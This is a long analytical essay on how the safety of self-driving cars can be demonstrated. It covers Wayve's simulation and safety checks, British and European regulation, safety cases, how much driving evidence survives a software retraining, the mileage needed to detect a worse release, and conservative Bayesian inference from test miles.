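Wayve can test many more situations with its GAIA world models, networks that generate realistic driving video. The driving network responds to the generated images, so engineers can make a pedestrian step into the road thousands of times without endangering anyone. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a presentation by a Wayve executive, describes GAIA as a source of synthetic data. *Wayve* (2026), another page of the unofficial guide, links the 2025 version, GAIA-3, to safety evaluation.

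The most important safety figure is how well failures in simulation predict failures on the road. A world model also learns from recorded driving, so its training data may lack the same rare hazards as the driving network's. If neither was trained on footage of a loose horse, the simulated horse may behave unrealistically, and the car may pass the test only because of that. Running more scenes in the same simulator would not correct this error.

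Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told Sequoia Capital that developers can't just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away", and that the architecture has to support a "robust behavioral safety case". Wayve's Emergency Reflex and its "safety expert sub-system" may be the parts of that architecture that check the network's driving.

Knowing the check's recall, the share of real dangers it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, would help outsiders judge it. Fabris claims both are high. If the network plans a dangerous path every 10,000 miles and the check catches 99% of these, one gets through every million miles. But a check with 99% recall on known hazards could have much lower recall on new ones, especially if it learned from the same data as the network. Low precision is dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

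### What British law requires

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising self-driving cars in Great Britain. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. Wayve's London cars don't meet this definition. They have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

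Operators can apply for a separate permit to carry passengers without a driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced the regulations in April. In September, TfL said no operator had begun its approval process for fully autonomous vehicles.

Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write the principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect.

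The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on it in June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gives the closing date as 9 September and says the final text should go to Parliament in 2027. The technology trade body techUK reports that the department will now analyse the responses (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

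The draft sets a standard "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver. The department considers this higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers. Ten principles describe the expected behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early deployments to be too small to give statistically significant results, and some local collision data are unreliable. Collision figures also come too late to help with the initial authorisation. TechUK supports the decision.

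For a fleet the size of Wayve's, the first reason is clearly right. But assessing behaviour instead assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as them, as the department openly states. This is less certain for a neural network than for a person. Someone who handles fifty junctions well will probably handle the next one well too, whereas a network may have a fault that appears at a single junction, as NHTSA suspected of Tesla's FSD in Joppa, Maryland.

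### How statistics could test the British standard

The draft's tenth principle requires comparisons with human drivers to use British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules, in similar places and circumstances. Nobody records the crash rate of such drivers directly, so analysts would have to estimate it.

Suppose impaired and distracted drivers account for 10% of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.4 times that of the careful drivers, so the careful drivers' rate is 71% of the average. A car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver would still fail the standard.

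The calculation requires an estimate of the miles the excluded drivers cover, which police crash records can't provide. Removing these drivers' crashes but keeping their miles would give a benchmark of 64% of the average, which is too strict.

Tests of behaviour produce results faster because a car meets crossings and junctions far more often than it crashes. If a car gives way at all 3,000 crossings where someone is waiting, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, a driver who came to ten such crossings a day would fail to give way about once every 100 days, which isn't good enough. With 30,000 successes and no failures, the limit falls to one in 10,000, or about one failure every three years. Tesla's fixed-route study included over 47,000 crosswalk tests, so testing on this scale is practical. Careful human drivers could cover the same routes to provide a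 benchmark.

Collision data become useful once a larger fleet is on the road. The Act requires the transport secretary to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, and only collision data can show whether the cars have made British roads safer.

### Safety cases

A developer has to combine road tests, simulations and engineering checks into a single argument, called a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Waymo's Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines a safety case as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

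Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide safety case templates for systems that use machine learning. Their method combines claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim such as "the car is safe in London" is too vague to test, so the developer divides it into smaller claims, such as that the car gives way to pedestrians, stops safely if a camera fails, and remains safe after an update. Track tests, simulations and operators' records might support the claim about pedestrians.

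Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a series of near-misses at crossings. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. For instance, a record without collisions at crossings proves little about the network if operators often took over before the car reached a crossing. The developer could respond by simulating what would have happened without each takeover.

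Bloomfield and colleagues mention UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as an example of an outcome-based approach. It requires a safety case but doesn't set a number of miles a car must drive. The developer uses operating statistics to support particular claims and to keep testing them after launch. Each claim is tied to "safety performance indicators" with thresholds. If the safety case assumes that the car misses a red light at most once in a million encounters and the fleet's data show a higher rate, the developer has to correct the case and probably the car.

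ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, takes a similar approach. It calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the training data, the design and the tests, and for monitoring once the cars are in use. Driving statistics are therefore one kind of evidence among several. They can show, for example, that cars are encountering conditions that were rare in the training data.

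A proposed UN regulation on automated driving would also require a safety case and monitoring in service. In June the Department for Transport expected the regulation, if adopted, to take effect in early 2027.

Wayve's safety case appears to be unfinished. Its advertisement for a principal safety case engineer, online in September 2026, lists as one of the job's goals that "a clear and credible safety case architecture exists" for its first robotaxi and driver-assistance products. Some version must already exist, since Wayve is also advertising for someone to put its safety case into practice in several cities. The principal engineer will work independently of the engineering and product teams, a sensible safeguard against the company writing a case to justify a launch it has already planned.

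There appears to be no public safety case for the London service. Developers can publish a shortened version, as with TRL's *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles*, which covers another London trial with safety drivers. A similar document from Wayve would show how much of its case depends on the operators.

### Whether evidence transfers between cities and vehicles

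Wayve combines evidence from many places because the same network drives in all of them. The company says the model applies general concepts of driving to new situations, such as hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps. Kendall told Ingenia that performance improves as the AI becomes more general. The training data come from more than 70 countries, according to CoreWeave, which supplies Wayve's computing. If giving way is the same skill everywhere, successful driving in Yokohama is also evidence about how the network will drive in London.

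A city's crash rate depends on how often each kind of situation occurs there and how likely the network is to crash in it. If the likelihood of a crash in each kind of situation is the same everywhere, Wayve can estimate it from all its driving and then apply it to London's mix of situations. A simple average across cities would not work because their mixes differ. For example, a network that makes one serious error per million ordinary junctions and 20 per million junctions crowded with cyclists would make about 2 errors per million junctions in a city where 5% are crowded, and 10.5 in a city where half are.

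To do this calculation, Wayve has to know which situations its data cover. *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes a framework for testing driving datasets that Wayve developed with WMG, a research group at the university. The framework is based on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Innovate UK Business Connect says the framework should scale to different domains. Testing a dataset can reveal that it has too few examples of wet roundabouts at night, but Wayve still has to show that the car can handle them.

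The main objection is that a network may be more likely to fail in some cities than in others, even in situations that look alike, because signs, road markings and local habits differ. The University of Cambridge notes that British road layouts and traffic laws differ significantly from those in the United States, where most Level 4 testing has taken place. Wayve's expansion to the US is evidence both for and against this objection. The system adapted with only 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. But Wayve still found it useful to retrain on local data, and retraining produced a new network with no driving record of its own.

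A combined record can also hide a city where the system is dangerous. Suppose the system crashes once every 2 million miles in nine cities and once every 200,000 miles in a tenth. With equal mileage in each, the average is about one crash every million miles, and more driving in the first nine will not reveal the problem. The AI-500 Roadshow averaged about 2,800 miles per city at the assumed speed, so the chance of seeing no crash in the dangerous city would be about 99%.

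Waymo, which has far more evidence than Wayve, still collects local data. Its staff drove tens of thousands of miles in London before it started autonomous tests there with specialists behind the wheel, and it used data from those drives to train its system in a simulation of the city. Waymo also cites its driverless record in the US.

Moving the network to another vehicle raises similar problems, because the cameras may be at a different height and the brakes may respond differently. At 30 miles an hour, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds before braking adds about 2.7 metres to the stopping distance. Wayve trains on several types of vehicle to make the network less sensitive to these differences, but it would need to test the network in the Nissan itself to show that this has worked.

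Wayve may already have the data for a useful test of its claim about cities. It could compare the rate of operator takeovers in the 13 or so roadshow cities where it had no data with the rate in the other 77. If operators took over once every 100 miles and the cars drove equally far in each city, there would be about 360 takeovers in the first group and 2,140 in the second. The margin of error on the ratio of the two rates would be only about 11%, or somewhat more if takeovers cluster at particular places. Wayve would have to allow for some cities being harder to drive in, but similar rates would be good evidence that the model's skills transfer to new cities.

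## Retraining and the loss of accumulated evidence

When Wayve retrained its network on American data, the new network started without a driving record of its own. Tesla has the same problem with every release it sends to customers. The miles one release has driven are direct evidence only about that release, so a developer loses part of its safety evidence each time it retrains.

### What carries over from one release to the next

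Suppose a release has crash rate λ₁ and its successor has crash rate λ₂. The old release's crashes and miles give an estimate of λ₁, but they are evidence about λ₂ only if there is a reason to think the two rates are related, for example that λ₂ is no higher than λ₁. That reason must come from other evidence, because the new network drove none of those miles.

With modular software, engineers can often tell from the code which earlier evidence still applies after a change. If they correct the function that decides when to turn across oncoming traffic, they can list every other function that uses its output. If lane keeping on motorways is not on the list, the car's record of lane keeping still applies. The analysis can be wrong, since functions sometimes affect each other in unexpected ways, such as by competing for processor time, but it narrows down what the engineers have to test again.

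Retraining an end-to-end policy changes weights that many manoeuvres share, so engineers can't list the manoeuvres it will affect. If a release makes 20 dangerous errors per million miles, and retraining removes 15 but introduces 5 new ones, the new release makes half as many errors. However, the 5 new errors occur in situations that the old release handled well. Supervising drivers have learned to trust the car in those situations, so they may be slow to catch the new errors.

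*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimated that proving a sufficiently low death rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and argued that any change to the planning or control software would require collecting that much data again. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and had a commercial interest in this conclusion because the company was developing the alternative they proposed, a set of mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance.

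Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that standard statistical methods require the probability of failure to be the same in past operation and future use. Analysts therefore treat any change to the system or its use as invalidating the old evidence.

Discarding all evidence from earlier releases is probably too pessimistic. Successive releases are likely to share much of their design and training data, so a network whose predecessor drove billions of miles safely is more likely to be safe than one from an unknown company. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the more moderate point that every software update can weaken predictions from past crash data. A car that has crashed less often than human drivers may lose that advantage if an update introduces a major safety problem.

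### Releases in Tesla's collision tables

Tesla breaks down the collision rates in its European dossier by road class, by how the car was driven, and by year and quarter, but it lists no breakdown by software release. The 2024 figures therefore combine months when highway driving still used hand-written logic with the first weeks after the neural network replaced it.

The 2025 figures also combine several releases. Version 14 began to replace version 13 around October 2025, the last month in the collision tables, so the tables cover at most a few weeks of its use. When RDW approved FSD in April 2026, Tesla's American customers had been using version 14 for about half a year, but nearly all the American collisions in the dossier involved older networks.

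A bad release can go unnoticed in quarterly figures. In early 2026 Tesla's customers were on course to drive 2 billion miles on FSD in one quarter, according to Drive Tesla Canada. At 0.20 major collisions per million miles, the rate in the dossier, they would have about 400 collisions, with a margin of error of 10%. If a release with a 20% higher collision rate arrived halfway through the quarter, the average would rise by only about 10%, which could easily be chance.

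Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest logging the software version with every decision of a car's safety monitor. An assessor could then count one version's failures in a narrow set of conditions, such as junctions with traffic lights in dry daylight. They also show that when logs omit the type of failure, even an analyst who tries to be conservative can make dangerously optimistic claims.

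Tesla gives NHTSA the software version number for many crashes but redacts it from the public copies of the reports. It could publish the number of collisions and miles driven for each release.

### How many miles it takes to detect a worse release

Even with those figures, a moderately worse release would be hard to detect. The formula for the randomised trial of access to FSD also works for two releases. The power is again 80%, but 1.96 replaces 1.645 because a new release may be better or worse, which calls for a two-sided test at the 5% level. With rates per million miles, the distance each release must drive, in millions of miles, is

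n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

If the old release has 0.20 major collisions per million miles and the new one has 20% more, or 0.24, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.44 / 0.0016, or about 2,160 million miles for each release. Over that distance, the old release would have about 430 major collisions and the new one about 520.

The whole fleet would have to run the new release for 108 days at the 20 million miles a day that Drive Tesla Canada reported in early 2026. By then, the new release would have caused about 86 more major collisions than the old one would have.

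| Increase in major-collision rate | Miles needed on each release | Days at 20 million miles a day | Miles needed on the new release if the old rate is already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 billion | 412 | 4.3 billion |
| 20% | 2.2 billion | 108 | 1.2 billion |
| 50% | 390 million | 20 | 240 million |
| 100% | 120 million | 6 | 80 million |

The last column shows the most that a long record for the old release can reduce the driving needed on the new one. If the old release has driven so far that its rate is practically certain, chance variation in its count no longer matters, and λ₁ drops out of the sum in the numerator. For a 20% increase, this cuts the driving needed on the new release by almost half, to about 59 days.

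Releases usually don't stay in use that long. Version 14 was Tesla's latest for about 13 months, but it had at least five releases (14.1, 14.2.2.5, 14.3, 14.3.3 and 14.3.7), so each was current for at most eleven weeks on average. That would be enough to detect a 50% increase, but not a 20% difference between two such releases.

The falling collision rate has offset some of the benefit of the fleet's growth. By late November 2026 the fleet was driving about 40 million miles a day, but the major-collision rate in Tesla's latest report had fallen to 0.17 per million miles. Detecting a 20% increase from this rate would take about 2.5 billion miles on each release, or about 64 days.

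These totals assume that cars drive in similar conditions under both releases. Cars running a November release will encounter more ice and darkness than those running a May release, which could easily change the collision rate by 20%. Gradual release, in which the developer first updates a small, preferably random, share of the cars, limits the harm from a bad update and lets the developer compare both releases in the same weather.

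### Extrapolating from earlier releases

Another option is to treat the changes as part of the evidence. Software reliability growth models assume that a program contains faults that cause failures at random, and that developers try to fix each fault once it has caused a failure. As they remove faults, the distance between failures grows, and the model extrapolates that trend.

In one of the simplest models, every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults and each one causes a failure once every 10,000 miles on average. At first the program fails about every 100 miles. After 10,000 miles, the developers have found and fixed about 63 faults, and the remaining 37 cause a failure about every 270 miles. Other models assume that the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later repairs reduce the failure rate less.

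Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to Waymo's disengagement reports in California, which covered 528 disengagements over 51 months. Waymo reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to check how much the placement affected the results. After each disengagement, every model predicted the distance to the next one.

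The predictions disagreed, so Zhao and colleagues compared them with the actual distances between disengagements. If a model is unbiased, the actual distance should be below its predicted median about half the time, below its predicted 90th percentile about 90% of the time, and so on. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After Zhao's team used these past errors to correct the predictions, four of the five models they present in detail roughly agreed. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

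Even an accurate model cannot establish that the newest release is safe, because the latest change may have greatly increased the failure rate, and the model can't reflect the increase until the next failure. The delay is short for disengagements, since a release ten times worse would probably have one within about 750 miles, but it can be very long for deaths. If an update raised a driverless fleet's death rate from one per billion miles to one per 100 million, the fleet would still have an even chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. That is nearly seven times the autonomous mileage Tesla had announced for its robotaxis by early December 2026.

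The models also assume that repairs generally improve the software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that this may not hold for machine learning, where attempts to remove defects may just make the failure rate go up and down.

In the volunteer data on FSD, the average distance between critical disengagements hardly changed from version 11.4.4 to 12.6.4, then grew about fivefold by 14.2.2.5. A model fitted to the first two versions would probably not have predicted the later improvement, and it could also fail to predict a deterioration.

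Zhao and colleagues conclude that growth models are useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car meets a very strict safety requirement. They suggest that an assessor could also use the forecasts to help form an initial belief about the current release, and update that belief after later testing.

### Arguing that the new release is no worse

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues ask the assessor for the probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. They then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence in the new version consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

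Suppose the new release must have a failure rate below p, and the assessor has some initial confidence that each release meets a stricter rate, ε. The old release then drives an almost unlimited distance without a failure. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, its true rate is exactly ε. The new release has the same rate with probability φ, and otherwise just misses the requirement. If the new release drives n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that it meets the requirement is

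φe^(−εn) / (φe^(−εn) + (1 − φ)e^(−pn))

Before the new release has driven at all, n is zero and the formula reduces to φ. An assessor who is 80% sure that an update did no harm can therefore claim only 80% confidence in the new release, even if the old one drove billions of miles without a failure.

Without an old record, the same formula applies, but with the assessor's initial confidence that the new release meets the stricter rate in place of φ. The old record therefore helps only if the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm exceeds their initial confidence that a new system would be safe.

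Suppose that Tesla's robotaxis must have fewer than 0.70 major collisions per million miles, the rate for manual driving off highways, and that the stricter rate is half that, or 0.35.

| Assessor's starting point | Confidence before the new release drives | Miles without a major collision needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No old record, 50% initial confidence | 50% | 8.4 million |
| Long old record, 80% sure the update did no harm | 80% | 4.5 million |
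| Long old record, 90% sure | 90% | 2.1 million |
| Long old record, 95% sure | 95% | None |

Requiring fewer miles also makes the test easier for a good release to pass. A release that exactly meets the stricter rate has only a 5% chance of driving 8.4 million miles without a major collision, but a 47% chance of driving 2.1 million miles without one.

The argument then depends on how the assessor justifies φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can intervene when the existing system fails. If the monitor works as designed, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed, so φ can be high. The remaining doubt is about mistakes in the design or the analysis. Retraining, by contrast, can introduce failures in situations the old network handled well.

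A retrained network may be more like another of their examples, in which a separately developed system replaces the old one. The assessor knows from experience that systems of the new type are usually at least as safe as those of the old type, but doesn't know whether this is true no matter how good the old system was. Under this weaker belief, a better record for the old system can reduce confidence in the new one. In one of their calculations, confidence starts to fall after the old system has handled about 500 million demands, such as trips, without a failure.

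This happens because such a long record suggests that the old system is exceptionally safe, and under the weaker belief, the new system could still be worse than the old one when that is true. The same could happen with neural networks. If release quality varies partly by chance, the successor to an unusually good release will probably be worse.

Tesla could try to estimate φ from its own history. If none of its last 20 updates had increased the collision rate, it could be 95% confident that at most about 14% of updates are harmful, and so that φ is at least about 86%. But Tesla would first have to show that none of the 20 did harm, and checking a single update for a 20% increase in major collisions takes over 2 billion miles on the old release and as many on the new one. It would have to judge most updates by more frequent events, such as interventions.

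Regression tests, which rerun scenes that the old network handled well, can also support φ by revealing lost skills before release, but they cover only the scenes the developer has stored. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that an update meant to improve a car's performance doesn't necessarily improve its safety.

Salako and Muhammad mention a 2024 method that extends the approach by also using the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no faults. This helps when there is little data from after the change. Bishop and colleagues consider that belief plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for the control functions of autonomous cars.

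*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the weaker belief to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has already handled 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and additional winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

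Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further a fleet can drive at an acceptable risk after a period without accidents. In one example, a test fleet may drive three times as far as it already has. But they say that for consumer cars that change rapidly, the calculation applies only for the short periods between upgrades. A developer could keep counting miles driven before an upgrade if it convincingly showed that its changes did not reduce safety. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers who developed these methods acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove even when the argument accounts for changes to the car.

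### Safety cases and European rules on updates

A safety case can include claims about how the developer makes changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that recent standards and research call for an argument that the product is safe now and will stay safe over future releases. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template in which the developer has to show that the changes it agrees to make are adequate, that it will implement and deploy them correctly, and that it has adequate tools and procedures for doing so.

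Evidence about the development process can carry over when the network changes. But it accumulates slowly, because each release counts as only one more test of the process, no matter how many miles it drives.

European rules also concentrate on the process. UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, the carmaker must identify the vehicles and software concerned, assess whether the update affects any approved system, and record the assessment. Identification numbers allow an inspector to check which approved software a car is running. If an installation fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

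If an update changes the details an EU approval is based on, the carmaker has to inform the authority that granted the approval. The authority may find that the existing tests still apply and revise only the documents, or it may require new tests and extend the approval. RDW had to approve Tesla's November 2026 cut to the maximum speed offset.

Such rules work best when engineers can say which approved functions an update affects. Retraining an end-to-end policy may affect all of them. The rules don't set a minimum mileage for a new release, and a requirement of 2 billion miles before release would be impossible to meet.

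Authorities could instead require every retrained network to repeat the same track, road and simulation tests before release. Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to monitor their driver-assistance systems in use and report to the authority. If those reports gave collisions and miles for each release, the authority could at least detect within days or weeks that an update had doubled the rate of major collisions. The time needed would depend on how many cars had the update.

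## Conservative Bayesian inference from test miles

RAND calculated its figure of 275 million miles without using any prior knowledge about the car. An assessor usually has some, such as how the car performed in simulation or whether it has a separate emergency-braking system. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test miles, but the usual method requires the assessor to say how probable every possible death rate is, and few people could defend a statement that detailed.

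In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the car has met its design goal. Many probability distributions fit that statement, so the assessor finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car after the test and reports that confidence. Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011. Early work applied it to conventional systems such as nuclear protection software, where assessors expect no failures. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues extended it to autonomous cars, which sometimes fail.

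### Why ordinary priors can mislead

The prior is the probability distribution an assessor starts with. People without a well-founded prior often pick a standard one, such as the uniform prior, which treats every death rate from zero to one per mile as equally likely. Nobody who believed this would allow the car on the road, because it implies an even chance that the car kills someone at least every two miles on average, and only a 1 in 92 million chance that it is as safe as a human driver.

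An odd prior has little effect when there is plenty of data, but it can determine the result when there are few deaths. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on very low and very high rates than the uniform prior does. If no deaths occur, an assessor needs 275 million miles to be 95% confident that a car is as safe as a human when using the uniform prior, but only about 176 million when using the Jeffreys prior. In two examples from Zhao and colleagues, the uniform prior requires 21% more miles than the Jeffreys prior after one death, but only 1% more after 43 deaths.

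### Deriving the simplest case

Let p be the highest acceptable death rate per mile, and let ε be the lower rate that the developers aimed for. Before the test, the assessor believes with probability t that the car's true rate is ε or lower. The car then drives n miles without a death.

If the true rate is x, the chance of a clean record is (1 − x)^n, which falls as x rises. The worst case follows from where the assessor's probability could lie:

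- The probability t belongs to rates of ε or lower. A clean record favours the lowest rates, so the least favourable position for t is the highest one allowed, ε itself.
- The remaining 1 − t belongs to rates above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies above p.
- A clean record counts most strongly against the highest rates, so doubt survives best just above p.

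Bayes' theorem weights these two possibilities by how well each explains the clean record:

confidence = t(1 − ε)^n / [t(1 − ε)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

The formula is easier to follow as odds. The odds that the car is safe enough start at t/(1 − t), and n clean miles multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n). To reach a confidence of c, the car therefore needs

n = ln[c(1 − t) / ((1 − c)t)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If t is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply them by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If t is 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the record has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Both results match the published ones.

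| Initial confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a car only as safe as a human would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |

CBI and RAND's calculation require about the same distance when the assessor is initially 50% confident that the car is safe. A more doubtful assessor needs more miles than RAND's calculation requires, because the test record must outweigh that doubt before they can call the car probably safe. RAND's calculation has no such step because its 95% is not a probability that the car is safe.

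With a strong initial belief, the shorter test is a poor way to detect a mistaken t, as the last column shows. A car no safer than a human driver would have nearly an even chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car with three times the human death rate would have a 10% chance.

The choice of ε matters much less when it is well below p. If the developers had aimed for a tenth of the human rate instead of a hundredth, the required distance would rise only from 69 million to 76 million miles. At nine tenths of the human rate, it would be about 685 million miles. No distance can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the probability is spread below ε.

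CBI is more practical when the requirement is modest, as it may be for the farm and industrial vehicles in restricted areas that Zhao and colleagues mention. If such a vehicle is allowed to fail once every 1,000 miles, and the assessor is already 90% sure that it fails at most once every 10,000, about 830 miles without a failure are enough. The rule of three would require 3,000.

An assessor also has to recalculate the worst-case prior for each question, because a prior that is conservative for one question can be optimistic for another. For example, an assessor with the 90% belief might find the prior that gives the highest expected death rate, then use it to calculate their confidence that the rate is below p. After only 10 million clean miles, they would report 96% confidence, although the correct worst case gives 91%.

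### After a death

Suppose the car in the 69-million-mile example then kills someone. The developer finds no fault, blames bad luck and asks to continue the test. With the same beliefs as before, the car would need about 1.5 billion more miles without another death to get back to 95%.

The table gives the total distances Zhao and colleagues calculated for two other records with deaths. Every row uses 95% confidence.

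| Method | 43 deaths, claimed rate 0.872 per 100 million miles | 1 death, claimed rate 0.412 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's method | 4.97 billion miles | 243 million miles |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| CBI, 90% initial confidence | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

RAND's formula, in the first row, gives the distance needed to show that a fleet with the stated rate is better than the human rate of 1.09. The Bayesian rows give the distance needed to show that the true rate is no higher than the stated one, which is harder. The uniform prior is therefore a fairer comparison for CBI, which requires 12 times as many miles as that prior after 43 deaths and 3.4 times as many after one.

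A death changes the worst case that the assessor must consider. If the test record is clean, the worst case among cars that meet their safety goal is one that only just meets it. After a death, it is the safest possible car, because that car would have been the least likely to kill anyone. The assessor therefore has to set a limit on how safe a car could be. Zhao and colleagues assume a floor of one death per 10^15 miles, reasoning that some mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre on a highway, are unavoidable.

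The large totals depend heavily on that floor. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the floor would mean one death nationwide every 300 years. Mechanical failures surely cause deaths more often than that. With a floor of one death per trillion miles, or about three a year, the 78.9 billion miles fall to 45 billion, and the 3.88 billion fall to 2.2 billion. With no floor, a single death would reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of further driving could restore it.

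### When the miles are not independent

The calculation so far assumes that the outcome of each mile is independent of the one before. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the assessor to doubt this assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of a failure right after another failure. If the second is higher, failures tend to cluster.

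Suppose the assessor gives a probability d to such clustering. For a record without deaths, and as long as d is no larger than 1 − t, the worst-case confidence becomes

t(1 − ε)^n / [t(1 − ε)^n + (1 − t − d)(1 − p)^n + d(1 − p)]

The last term hardly matters at first, but it does not shrink as the miles accumulate. It represents a car that fails on every mile or on none, so after one clean mile, more driving provides no information.

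In the example with 90% initial confidence, a 1% doubt about clustering raises the required mileage from 69 million to 82 million miles. A 5% doubt makes 95% confidence impossible, because worst-case confidence never rises above 94.7%. At 10%, the doubt about clustering accounts for all of the assessor's doubt about the car, so a clean record cannot raise confidence.

More clean miles can reduce confidence. With the 1% doubt, confidence falls back below 95% after about 14 billion miles. Even a car that just meets its goal would be expected to have 1.6 deaths over that distance, so a clean record starts to look suspicious because the test routes may have been unusually easy or the logging may have missed failures. Tesla's lost crash transmissions show that missed failures are a realistic possibility.

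One or two isolated failures can help because they rule out both a car that fails on every mile and a car that never fails. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after much more driving. Clustered failures require even more. If the assessor thought clustering at least as likely as the car meeting its goal, a few isolated failures would keep the worst-case confidence at zero permanently.

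These results are better read as warnings about the independence assumption than as realistic forecasts, because a car that fails on every mile or on none is an extreme case. The model links each mile only to the one before it, and Salako and Zhao acknowledge that real dependence can last longer or change over time. A single sequence of miles also describes a fleet poorly, because many cars running the same network can make the same error at once.

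### When records omit the type of failure

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad studied a related problem, using the example of a safety monitor that either allows the driving system's plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed.

The missing detail makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can matter greatly after one failure. Suppose the assessor believes that no monitor is perfect, but has not ruled out a good one that raises occasional false alarms and never misses a danger. A missed danger in the log rules out that monitor, so the worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there. An analyst who knows only that a failure occurred would calculate that confidence can recover.

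The assessor can avoid the permanent zero by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure. For a pedestrian detector, the assessor could cite published tests, which have repeatedly found both false alarms and missed pedestrians. Even then, recovery after a failure can take far longer when the log records the type of failure. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An analyst who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't.

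When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible type and reporting the lowest. Popov found that CBI was not always conservative compared with a method that distinguishes between a car's operating modes. Salako and Muhammad similarly reply that the guarantee holds only for a given model and set of evidence. If an analyst leaves out known details, a fuller analysis may justify less confidence.

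The same problem should arise with crash counts that combine different types of crash, and outsiders cannot separate the types in Tesla's data because the company redacts its crash descriptions. However, the worked examples concern individual decisions by a monitor, and the researchers have not converted these error rates into crashes per mile. An end-to-end system without a separate monitor would have no such decisions to log.

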